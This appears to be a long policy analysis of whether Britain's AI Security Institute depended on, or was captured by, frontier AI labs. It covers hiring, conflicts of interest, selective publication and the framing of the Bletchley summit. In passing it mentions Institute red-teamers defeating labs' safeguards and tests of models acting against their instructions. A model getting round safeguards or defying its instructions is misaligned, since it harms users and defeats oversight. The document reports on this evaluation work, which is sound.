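Three days before the AI Safety Institute published its first results, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that evaluation had become the dominant approach to AI safety at such bodies, and that it was inadequate. Its researchers, who had spoken to dozens of people in industry, universities and civil society, argued that companies can train a model on the test questions and that a small change after testing can undo a safety feature. They added that a model's safety depends on how people use it, which a laboratory test can't fully capture. The Ada Lovelace Institute published a longer study, *Under the radar?*, in July 2024, which concluded that evaluations were useful but not enough on their own, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

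The Ada Lovelace Institute's main complaint was that the AI Safety Institute had too little power. It wanted the safety institute to be able to demand models, training data and documents, and to block releases that seemed too dangerous. It argued that a testing regime was not meaningful without a legal power of approval.

Events later that year supported much of this. Anthropic released Sonnet after both institutes had defeated its safeguards, and OpenAI supplied a version of o1 that differed from the public one. But the claim that testing without a veto is meaningless goes too far, because a company may fix a flaw once testers show how it works.

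The Institute's case for confidential cooperation is that it leads developers to fix problems. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), the Institute's director, wrote that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, and that the Institute's collaborations with developers drove "concrete mitigations". Ticong likewise reports that the Institute's findings led to changes in Anthropic's defences. A company is more likely to let testers examine an unfinished safeguard if it trusts them to report problems privately. Security researchers often handle flaws in ordinary software the same way, telling the manufacturer first and publishing once there is a fix.

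The argument is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from the Institute and the companies, which both want the partnership to look successful. Beaumont did not say how many of the flaws the companies fixed, how long the fixes took, or whether the companies declined to fix any. Security researchers normally name the product when they publish, and the Institute could do the same after a fix without helping attackers much.

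Private cooperation works best on flaws that a company is willing to fix, but it doesn't help much when the company and the Institute disagree about whether a model is ready for release.

### Softened, selective or narrow

Critics who say that dependence weakened the AI Security Institute's tests could mean three things. One is that the Institute found something serious and reported it as minor. No public evidence shows this, and the reports on safeguards and on the July incident count against it. The American team tested Sonnet separately and reached the same conclusion about the safeguards, but this is only a partial check because that team also relied on voluntary agreements. The Institute has also revised its estimates in the more alarming direction. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its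 internal estimate was 4.7 months, and it published that figure in May along with evidence that the newest models were ahead of even that trend. Finding subtler softening would require comparing drafts with the published versions.

There is better evidence that the Institute published selectively. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 systems, but the titles and summaries in its blog archive named only five as the subject of an evaluation, four from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. By late October 2026 they still hadn't named a Gemini model, although Google DeepMind was reportedly the first of the big developers to give pre-release access. Google may have asked for confidentiality, or the Institute may have found nothing in Gemini that it thought worth a separate post. The public doesn't know why it has learned much more about some companies' models than about others'.

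The Institute may also have reported honestly on a narrow set of questions, and this explanation fits the record best. The named evaluations mostly cover hacking and, more recently, models that act against their instructions. The *Trends Report* covers political persuasion, emotional dependence and the use of AI agents in finance, but the Institute set aside "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned that existing tests were particularly poor at detecting harm to minority groups, and none of these publications fills that gap.

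Dependence explains some of the narrowness. The Institute admitted in the *Trends Report* that it might be underestimating what models can do, partly because it often could not fine-tune them. It also used less computing power than it could have, though this was its own choice.

The Institute also never says whether a company should release a model, the judgement that could harm a lab most. In 2024 it said it took no view on whether the models it tested were "safe" or "unsafe", and both joint reports carry a similar disclaimer. Ministers had ruled out such judgements in the founding paper, before the Institute had tested anything, so this was not a concession that labs won during testing.

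## Hiring from the labs

The Institute needed people who knew how to test frontier models, and in 2023 the government had almost none. When Hogarth became chair that June, his department employed about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce. The researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to join in April. Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said in May that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth argued that this could not be true if society was to cope with rapid progress in AI.

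Many of the people with the right experience worked for the companies that the Taskforce was supposed to test. According to the capture argument, officials can absorb an industry's outlook by dealing with it. If so, people who have worked in the industry for years are more likely to have absorbed it.

### Years of experience as a target

Hogarth promised to judge the team by its researchers' combined years of work in frontier AI, which he called "our core KPI" (key performance indicator). The total rose from 3 years in June 2023 to over 50 in September, and the Frontier AI Taskforce put it at 150 at the end of October. By January 2024 it was 168, and the team had 23 technical researchers.

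A team that wants to raise its total years of AI experience has a good reason to recruit from the labs, because training a frontier model costs so much that few people outside the big companies have done it. An engineer with eight years at DeepMind would add eight years to the total, while a bank auditor with twenty years' experience would add none, even though the auditor might know far more about getting records out of a reluctant company.

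Hogarth did not define frontier experience in these reports. His measure favoured people from the labs, but he evidently counted other experience too, since Rajkumar came from a PhD and counted for three years. The former employers he listed in September were DeepMind, Microsoft and three research organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human Compatible AI.

### Where the senior staff came from

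The table gives the backgrounds of the early leaders and two advisory board members, according to official biographies and The Star.

| Person | Role | Came from | Ties to a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investment | Early investor in Anthropic |
| Ollie Ilott | First director | The prime minister's private office | None listed |
| Adam Beaumont | Later interim director | GCHQ | None listed |
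| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | OpenAI | Led OpenAI's governance team |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | Google DeepMind | Led safety teams there and at OpenAI; earlier at Google Brain |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | University of Oxford | None listed |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | University of Oxford | Collaborated with DeepMind from its early days |
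| David Krueger | Helped plan the research in 2023 | University of Cambridge | None listed |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Worked on social harms in 2023 | Humane Intelligence, a non-profit | None listed; earlier led an ethics team at Twitter |
| Paul Christiano | Adviser | Alignment Research Center, a non-profit | Ran a safety team at OpenAI |
| Yoshua Bengio | Adviser | Université de Montréal | None listed |

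The biographies list only three of these eleven people, Leung, Irving and Christiano, as former lab employees. Christiano was the only one of the three among the advisory board's first seven members. The other six included three national security officials and a family doctor. In February 2024, two of the three research directors were Oxford academics.

People from the labs did reach the top technical posts, though. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and chief scientist were both former OpenAI employees, according to its website. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving recalls that in his first few days officials asked him to check the technical wording of the commitments that companies would make at the Seoul summit. A few months earlier he had worked for Google DeepMind, whose parent company was going to sign them. There are no public drafts to show whether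 his advice made the commitments stricter or looser.

Krueger and Chowdhury, neither of whom came from a lab, had left by February 2024. Hogarth wrote that Krueger was returning to academic work and advocacy on AI safety, and that Chowdhury would collaborate in other ways, partly to concentrate on other projects. Summerfield took charge of research on societal impacts.

The Taskforce also relied on outside organisations, 11 of them by October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024. None of the 11 was a frontier lab, but some had close connections with one. ARC Evals, part of the centre that Christiano co-founded, had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the security company Trail of Bits' work for the Taskforce, had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing software.

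The field was small, so recruitment depended partly on personal contacts. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth thanked researchers who had been telling people they knew to join the Taskforce, and others who had promoted its work to the heads of AI companies. He also recalled that a possible recruit had doubted in July 2023 that the team would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Kwak would expect status and relationships to influence officials in these conditions, but these anecdotes don't show that anyone's opinions changed.

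Some staff had formed their views before they worked at a lab. Before she went to OpenAI, Leung had written a doctorate on AI governance and, according to GovAI (*Jade Leung*), helped found that research group. Her concern about advanced AI therefore can't simply have come from OpenAI. The government may still have hired officials who agreed with the labs on important points, because both were recruiting from the same small group of people.

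### Pay and the way back

Hogarth wrote in October 2023, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." In May 2026 The Star reported that the maximum salary for staff below the senior leadership was £145,000 a year, and that many staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

Someone whose main aim was money would have chosen the lab, so the pay gap makes it less likely that the companies could buy these officials. But some staff described the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay. If they hope to work for one of a handful of labs afterwards, they have a reason not to make enemies there.

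There seems to be no public count of staff who have moved from the Institute to a lab. The two most senior recruits from the labs chose work outside them when they gave up their posts in 2026. Irving announced that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a non-profit. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) cites personal circumstances for Leung's move to the part-time role of Vice-Chair, which she combines with a fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. These two cases are weak evidence of what younger engineers will do when they leave.

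The staff known to have been lent to the government came from non-profits. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project helped develop tests of AI's social effects. A research scholar at GovAI, who is a member of Matt Clifford's family, also spent time in the department. The Institute's founding paper raised the possibility of borrowing staff from companies, but it is unclear whether any lab lent someone.

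Some of the technical staff came from outside industry. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks the labs' safeguards, joined the Institute after studying at Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. In spring 2026, his team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot.

### An adviser with two jobs

In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, replaced Clifford with Leung as his AI adviser. Leung had worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She remained the Institute's chief technology officer and split her week between the two jobs.

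When Jade Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser, her combination of duties was a bigger problem than her past employment at OpenAI, as she had already been in government for almost two years. In 2023 ministers had deliberately left the growth of the AI industry to DSIT so that the Institute could concentrate on safety. But the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* tied her new role to economic growth and to helping "unlock the benefits" of AI. When she stepped back a year later, the AI minister thanked her for establishing AI Growth Zones, which are meant to attract data centres. The official in charge of the Institute's technology was thus also helping to promote the industry it tested, a conflict that someone from a university would also have faced in both roles.

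### What Hogarth and Clifford owned

Hogarth had invested in AI companies before he became chair. In *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, DSIT listed four holdings that fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, and two smaller companies, Conjecture and Lakera. Hogarth sold his shares in all of them except Stability AI, and arranged not to profit personally from that one. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had an interest in, and not to pass on confidential information.

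DSIT set the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, when Hogarth took the job, so he couldn't profit from anything that happened afterwards. This meant he gave up a large gain on his Anthropic stake. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The Star was reporting that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the decision "expensive". He remains a partner in the investment firm Plural, but takes no part in its decisions about companies within the Institute's scope.

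These strict terms make it hard to argue that Hogarth treated Anthropic leniently for money. But the public could not see them until DSIT first published the register on 18 October 2024, 16 months after he started. When the UK government appointed him, it said he would sell holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe, but did not name the companies. Earlier in 2024, a House of Lords committee had called for stronger governance of the Institute.

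Clifford represented Sunak in preparing the Bletchley summit and later joined the Institute's advisory board. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists shares in dozens of companies, but not in OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The awkward holding is Faculty, a British AI company that the Taskforce had named as a partner by October 2023. Clifford still owned shares in Faculty in January 2025, when he became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser and agreed to try to sell them. He had sold them by late February. Hogarth had also owned part of Faculty, and sold his stake although DSIT considered it outside the scope of his role.

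The register sets out detailed conditions for Clifford's post as AI Opportunities Adviser, including a ban on new investments in AI companies. It lists none for his summit role or his seat on the advisory board, though he may have agreed to some privately. It also leaves out the companies that his firm, Entrepreneur First, had invested in. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* attributes the omission to commercial sensitivity, the same reason ministers gave for not saying which models the Institute had tested. The newsletter also reports that Clifford failed to declare a role with an AI investment fund.

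Selling shares removes a motive for favouring a company, but it doesn't remove friendships or beliefs. Hogarth presumably invested in Anthropic because he thought well of it, and he could have kept that opinion after selling his shares. Rules on financial interests therefore offer little protection against cognitive capture.

### From Downing Street to Anthropic

The best-documented moves to a lab involve people who worked on the political side of the Bletchley summit. Sunak, who had announced the labs' promise of access in 2023, sought advice in 2025 from ACOBA, the committee that vetted jobs for former ministers and senior officials, on becoming a paid senior adviser to Anthropic (*Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, 2025). He took the job, and another at Microsoft. Liam Booth-Smith, who had been Sunak's chief of staff, left Downing Street in May 2024 and joined Anthropic's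 external affairs team a year later, subject to conditions (ACOBA, *Liam Booth-Smith*, 2025). At the beginning of September 2026 Clifford became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, a role dealing with governments outside North America.

The prime minister at the time of the summit, his chief of staff and his summit representative have all taken jobs with one of the companies whose models the summit was about. Clifford joined the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the Institute.

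None of this shows that anyone did Anthropic a favour in 2023. The company was much smaller then, and the first of these moves came 18 months after the summit. But Anthropic has gained people who know how British ministers and officials think about AI and whom to call. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued that such knowledge can weaken the government's position if it later wants to urge caution, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Start-ups can't afford to hire a former prime minister, so this advantage goes mainly to rich companies.

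Clifford's case also tested the conflict rules. When he joined Anthropic, he planned to go on chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious science and pays to use Anthropic's models. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had reviewed and approved the arrangement, provided he stood aside from any business in which a conflict could arise. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called it a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether the government would ever regard a conflict as too serious to manage in this way.

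The department had judged the arrangement acceptable, but three days after the letter Clifford announced that he would give up the chair. At the government's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford presented leaving as his own decision. Nobody has accused him of improper conduct, and both ARIA and Anthropic say he had no part in their dealings with each other.

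The same department had taken over much of DSIT's work, so this is some evidence of how the government handles conflicts involving the labs. It is only indirect evidence about the Institute, where Hogarth had to sell his shares rather than just stand aside. The Taskforce promised in 2023 that the usual business appointment rules would apply to its appointees when they left, but it is not clear how often those rules have been used.

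### What happened in finance

Much of the research on financial regulators suggests that they don't go easy on firms that might later employ them, though people have worried for decades that they do.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied the careers of American bank regulators. Their data came from the public CVs of federal and state officials, according to the Hoover Institution. They compared states and found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if regulators were trading leniency for jobs. Recruitment into regulation also rose at those times, and by more than departures did.

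The study suggests that regulators go into government partly to learn complicated rules, and that this knowledge is worth most to banks when officials enforce the rules vigorously. If so, an official who hopes for a private-sector job benefits from strict regulation. In a 2014 blog post, the economist John Cochrane called the study "a good first step" but stressed that its conclusions were tentative. The data show when people changed jobs but not how strict each of them had been, so they would not reveal a lenient official who left during a strict period.

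deHaan and colleagues (2015) looked more closely at what individuals did. They traced the later careers of lawyers who had handled accounting cases for the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market. On average, lawyers who went on to firms that defend clients against the commission had been more aggressive in their cases, though there were signs of leniency in some groups. A lawyer who wins tough cases shows future employers how good they are.

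*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* reports that firms employing former regulators were more likely to have a senior executive in charge of risk and a board committee to oversee it. The researchers found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a firm hired a regulator. They could see only public enforcement, and concluded that any trading of favours between firms and officials was "not flagrant".

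How far this applies to the Institute depends on the job. A member of Davies's team can impress a future employer by breaking a safeguard that everyone thought was solid, so the hope of a job at a lab could well make testers more rigorous. It is less likely to have that effect on officials who advise ministers on whether to legislate, because a lab probably wouldn't be impressed by a good argument for delaying its next product. There are also far fewer employers to choose from than in banking, so offending one does more harm to a person's job prospects.

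A bigger gap between these studies and the capture argument is that the studies looked for favours, not shared beliefs. They also followed people leaving government, while much of the concern about the Institute involves people joining it from the labs.

### Former insiders as critics

People who have worked at a lab know its weak points, and those who have worked on its best models know what to ask about them. This is an advantage to a body that can't demand documents. The Star reports that the Institute's researchers do not receive information about how the companies train their best models, although the Institute claims on its website to have "privileged access to their development approaches".

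Getting information from people who still work at a lab is harder. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI let go two safety researchers and a programme manager for allegedly sharing sensitive details with an outside testing group. The three dispute OpenAI's account, according to the Associated Press.

Some former employees are also among the labs' harshest critics. Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher at OpenAI, left in 2024 and complained that safety there had "taken a back seat to shiny products". About half of the company's safety staff left in the few months to that August, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune also reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, called the race to build artificial general intelligence "reckless". But Leike moved to Anthropic, so his complaint was about OpenAI rather than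 the whole industry. These cases show that people can leave a lab as critics, but not that the Institute hired such people.

Irving is better evidence, because the Institute did hire him and he has explained why he joined. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that most people at the labs mean well but that the market constantly pushes them to put speed before caution. He had also been uneasy about doing safety research that might speed up AI progress overall. This was a recruitment post on the Institute's website, so he had reason to speak well of the move. Still, his public complaint about commercial pressure at his former employers suggests that he had not simply adopted their view of themselves.

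In 2026 Irving admitted that he had nevertheless brought one of the labs' assumptions with him. When he left DeepMind, he thought that most of the safety research worth doing had to happen inside a company with full access to its models. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames his "AI lab blinders". He wrote that safety teams at the labs tend to choose from a narrow range of strategies, partly because of "a dose of groupthink". Irving, a senior official, was describing from his own experience something very like the effect that Kwak's theory predicts. But the influence came from working at the labs and weakened during his two years in government, whereas the capture argument is that officials become more like the industry the longer they deal with it.

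Even a harsh critic of the labs may share their view of the technology. A researcher who leaves because a company is rushing towards superhuman AI still believes the company is building it. People who think that claim is hype, or who care more about biased software in hiring and policing, were less likely to join a lab's safety team, and so less likely to reach the Institute by that route.

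## Who framed the problems the summits addressed

Critics of the Bletchley summit say the AI companies taught British officials what to worry about. In 2023 ministers published their definitions and agenda as they went along, so readers can compare their wording with the companies' and see who used it first.

### Where "frontier AI" came from

In April 2023 ministers still spoke of "foundation models". That summer, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed the term "frontier AI" for the few models that might need rules of their own. OpenAI posted the paper on its website on 6 July as *Frontier AI regulation* (2023).

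Of the paper's 24 authors, four listed an affiliation with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, and one each with Microsoft and the research arm of Cohere, another AI model developer. A ninth seems to have worked on it as an OpenAI contractor. Nobody from Anthropic was an author, although Anthropic's Jack Clark is thanked in the acknowledgements for feedback. Most of the others worked at universities, think tanks or research groups.

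The paper credits Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung of OpenAI, with setting its direction as well as with writing and research. Leung, who would become the Institute's chief technology officer, moved to the British government later that year. She had therefore helped to lead the paper that defined the Institute's subject while working for one of the companies the Institute would test. According to a note in the paper, the authors did not necessarily agree with every claim, and their employers might not either.

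Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic launched an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July, according to Kennedy in *Frontier Model Forum*. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models because only companies that built them could join.

The British government then used two definitions in two months. UKTN (2023) quoted the first when the Taskforce took its new name on 7 September. The government used the second in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which set out the summit's scope. Participating countries agreed a version of the second in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

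| Date in 2023 | Source | What counts as frontier AI | Is danger part of the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | "Highly capable foundation models" that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety | Yes |
| 26 July | Google, for the Forum | Large models that can do many tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" | No |
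| 7 September | UKTN, quoting the government | "Highly capable foundation models" dangerous enough to "severely threaten public safety and global security" | Yes |
| October | UK government, scope of the summit | General-purpose models that can do many tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | No |
| 1 November | UK government, Bletchley Declaration | Almost the October wording, plus some narrow systems that could cause harm | Only for the narrow systems |

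The government's September definition is a light edit of the one in the July paper. Anderljung and colleagues wrote of capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to" public safety and global security, and the government wrote of capabilities "that are sufficient to severely threaten" them. Officials very likely had the paper in front of them when they wrote the definition.

By October the government had moved to a definition much closer to the Forum's. Ministers openly wrote that theirs built on definitions used by "various civil society and corporate actors". The Government Office for Science (2023), which advises ministers on research, called the new definition "the government's chosen definition".

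The British government's change to the definition was an improvement. Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models on sale in 2023 did not yet seem to have capabilities as dangerous as the ones they had in mind, so a body using their definition might have had nothing to test. The Forum's definition, read literally, excludes every existing model, because a frontier model must be better than the best one that exists. British officials wrote "match or exceed", which brought GPT-4 into scope. They also wanted the summit to consider dangerous narrow systems, which Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left out because more targeted rules could cover them.

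The dates and wording are good evidence that British officials took the term from a group in which the labs were heavily represented. They are much weaker evidence of where officials got the concern itself. In June, before the paper came out, the UK government had already given the Taskforce the job of leading "vital AI safety research", and Hogarth was already talking about a global summit on AI safety. Leung probably didn't bring the wording into government herself, since she was not among the several recruits named on the day the Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Divya Siddarth, another of the paper's authors, was about to join on loan from her non-profit. But the paper had been public for two months, and any official could have read it.

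A meeting that spring fits the critics' account better. On 24 May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and the government's account of their discussion mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later he announced the summit. If the labs did persuade the prime minister, they probably did so around then. Internal papers from that spring would be far more informative than any comparison of definitions, but they are not public. It is also hard to isolate the labs' influence, because by then many people with no model to sell were telling him the same thing.

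### The agenda at Bletchley

On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit. The first was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI "and the need for action", so officials had decided before the summit that action was needed. Donelan had met a range of civil society groups (charities, unions and campaigners) the week before, and Clifford and his fellow representative Jonathan Black were starting talks with other countries and some of the AI companies.

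In the scope document, ministers concentrated on loss of control and on misuse, such as biological and cyber-attacks. They said they did not want to minimise misinformation, bias, discrimination or mass automation, but thought existing international bodies and national policies were the best places to deal with them.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the eight roundtables that made up the first day. Four were about risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society, which covered elections, crime, online safety and inequality. The other four were about what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. Three of the four risk sessions dealt with the dangers that the scope document emphasised, and the fourth covered all other risks.

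None of the eight chairs worked for a lab. Three were ministers from Britain, Canada and Singapore. The others were the British government's chief scientific adviser, a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a fellow of a Stanford policy centre, and the heads of the Carnegie Endowment and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies.

The chairs reported some conclusions that would have annoyed the labs. The session on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could build a system that would, but it still suggested that governments might consider restrictions on frontier development, "or potentially even a pause". Donelan's own session, on developers, concluded that company policies were no substitute for government standards and regulation. The scientists said that "current models are not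 the answer" and wanted the burden of proving safety to stay with the companies.

The Taskforce influenced the discussion more directly than the chairs' independence suggests. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Taskforce researchers had opened each roundtable with a presentation. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant who gave evidence with him, said that the Taskforce's early work had "animated" all the discussions, and acknowledged that much of that work had not been peer reviewed.

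Ministers later told the UK Parliament that attendees had "learned of the impact and urgency of the key risks" from these demonstrations and a government discussion paper, and had then recognised misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". Those were the subjects of the first three roundtables. The match is unsurprising, because Britain chose the subjects, supplied the evidence and wrote up the conclusions.

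If dependence on the labs affected the summit, these demonstrations are one likely way it did so. A team that needed the companies' models was showing ministers from around the world what those models could do. But only some demonstrations would have needed a lab's help. In one that Clifford described, researchers varied the hints they gave a model about a user's social class, and it gave less ambitious advice to someone who seemed working class. Anybody with a chatbot account could have done that. Officials have not said which of the other demonstrations, if any, used privileged access.

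### The objections and the government's reply

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the event a "missed opportunity". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. The signatories included the Trades Union Congress (TUC), its US counterpart the AFL-CIO, Amnesty International and Mozilla. They objected to a "closed door event" focused on the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted ministers to discuss people fired or refused loans by algorithms, police use of facial recognition and predictive software, and the small businesses and artists losing out to large technology companies.

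The letter is good evidence that many people thought the summit had the wrong priorities, but weaker evidence about who had set them. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that helped coordinate the letter, accused the government of letting businesses "set the UK's agenda", but the evidence was mostly that the companies had been invited and other people hadn't. Burke also pointed out that British public bodies were using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias. This suggests a different motive, because a government that uses flawed software on its own citizens has reasons to prefer a summit about bioweapons regardless of what the labs want.

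Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit. She told the leaders and executives there that she was one of "woefully few civil society voices in the room" (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). According to the AI Now Institute's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, she also described "a complete industry capture of this conversation" and warned that it would lead to regulation that entrenched the industry further.

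Kak is unusual among the critics in naming an assumption that officials shared with the labs, that "larger scale equals more capability". Clifford expressed it when he told MPs that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, that the models of 2024 would have had 10 to 100 times as much investment, and that more investment produced more capable systems. But officials had good reason to believe this, and the Institute's tests later showed models improving very quickly, so capture explains little of why officials agreed with the labs.

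Kak's larger point still holds, because it was about who benefits. Bigger models need chips, cloud computing and data that a handful of companies control, so treating growth in scale as inevitable leaves out the question of whether those companies should become so powerful. No roundtable at Bletchley was devoted to that question, although participants in the scientists' session warned against the concentration of power, and Clifford said that market concentration came up a lot. The Competition and Markets Authority had published an initial review of foundation models in September, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The British government was examining the problem, but not at the summit that brought together the heads of government and the heads of the companies.

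Clifford and Mian rejected the charge that they had ignored present harms. Clifford said that bias was a safety risk, that one roundtable had covered it and that the class demonstration contradicted "reports about us excluding this topic". Mian thought the division between people worried about present harms and those worried about existential ones had been "massively oversold". He said the civil society groups at the summit didn't fit neatly into either camp, and that the companies worked on bias and transparency too.

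They were right that the summit did not exclude present harms. The Bletchley Declaration has a paragraph on human rights, fairness, privacy and bias, which the countries called "critically important", but their plans for future cooperation are about frontier risk. Clifford himself said later in the same session that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and that countries still disagreed about whether bias and discrimination should count as a safety issue. It seems fair to say that the summit included present harms but gave priority to catastrophic ones. A House of Lords committee later reached a similar view of the government's policy as a whole.

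According to PoliticsHome, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that the government's original proposal was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity", and that it had broadened over the summer after feedback to include risks such as misinformation. So critics had some influence on the agenda, though mostly by adding risks to a list that others had started.

Ministers' best defence was that other bodies were dealing with bias. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, questioned Mian about this. Clark said that only six reports had appeared in more than a year under the government's voluntary standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they used. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, had announced during the summit week that the new US institute would give regulators technical guidance, including on discrimination. A draft American policy would also make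 government agencies report on their use of AI in policing, immigration decisions and the screening of tenants. Mian replied that British regulators could act under their existing powers, and that the Information Commissioner had done so.

The American comparison is awkward for both the government and the capture argument. American officials dealt with the same companies, had also obtained voluntary promises from them, and agreed with Britain about misuse and loss of control, yet they chose a much broader programme. The comparison is imperfect because most of the companies were within reach of American law, so the United States depended less on their goodwill. But it does show that a government could take the labs' warnings seriously without neglecting other problems.

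### Others with the same worries

Fear of advanced AI is older than most of the labs, and in one case the idea went from a university to a lab. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how humanity might lose control of machines smarter than humans. Sam Altman recommended it on his blog the following year, months before he helped found OpenAI.

By the spring of 2023 several eminent scientists were publicly raising similar concerns. In March Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter asking all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. At the end of May both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

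Bengio is the most useful of these witnesses. He was an academic who had asked for something the labs plainly didn't want, and the government gave him a seat on the Taskforce's advisory board and then chose him to lead the summit's science report. Hinton, by contrast, had been at Google for a decade. Signing the statement on extinction doesn't show that someone was independent of the labs, because Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei also signed it.

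Another possible source is effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many of them consider an AI catastrophe among the most important things to prevent. The movement's largest funder in this area was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Byline Times (2023) traced the foundation's connections to the Taskforce through Paul Christiano, another member of the advisory board. Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. When it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he worked for OpenAI and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's research centre, a partner of the Taskforce.

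If some of the researchers' backers had also funded a lab, the defence that officials were listening to independent researchers is weaker, though these connections do not show that a funder asked the British government for anything. The accusation that officials got their ideas from industry is also too simple if the labs, the non-profits and some of the academics had belonged to the same circle for years. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists both Karnofsky and Jack Clark in its acknowledgements. Officials who joined this conversation in 2023 would have found it hard to tell which ideas came from a company.

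The security services were more clearly separate from the AI companies. Before the summit the government published three papers on the risks, one of which drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. That paper predicted that generative AI would make attackers more capable and their attacks more effective. GCHQ already knew about hackers without OpenAI's help, and officials who had spent their careers on terrorism and hostile states would have put misuse near the top of any agenda. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* compares AI with the internet, which engineers built without much thought for security, and cyber-attacks have been a problem ever since. On that view, Bletchley was a chance to avoid repeating the mistake. These concerns don't depend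 on believing that AI will escape human control, so the security services' influence explains the half of the agenda about misuse much better than the half about loss of control.

Sunak's ambitions help explain why the agenda was so narrow. The European Union was already negotiating a law that covered bias and surveillance. The Council of Europe was drafting a treaty on AI and human rights, and the OECD, the G7 and the United Nations all had their own projects. Britain would have been a latecomer to any of these subjects, but nobody had yet held an international summit on the safety of the most advanced models. Ministers wrote that the summit should be "complementary and not duplicative".

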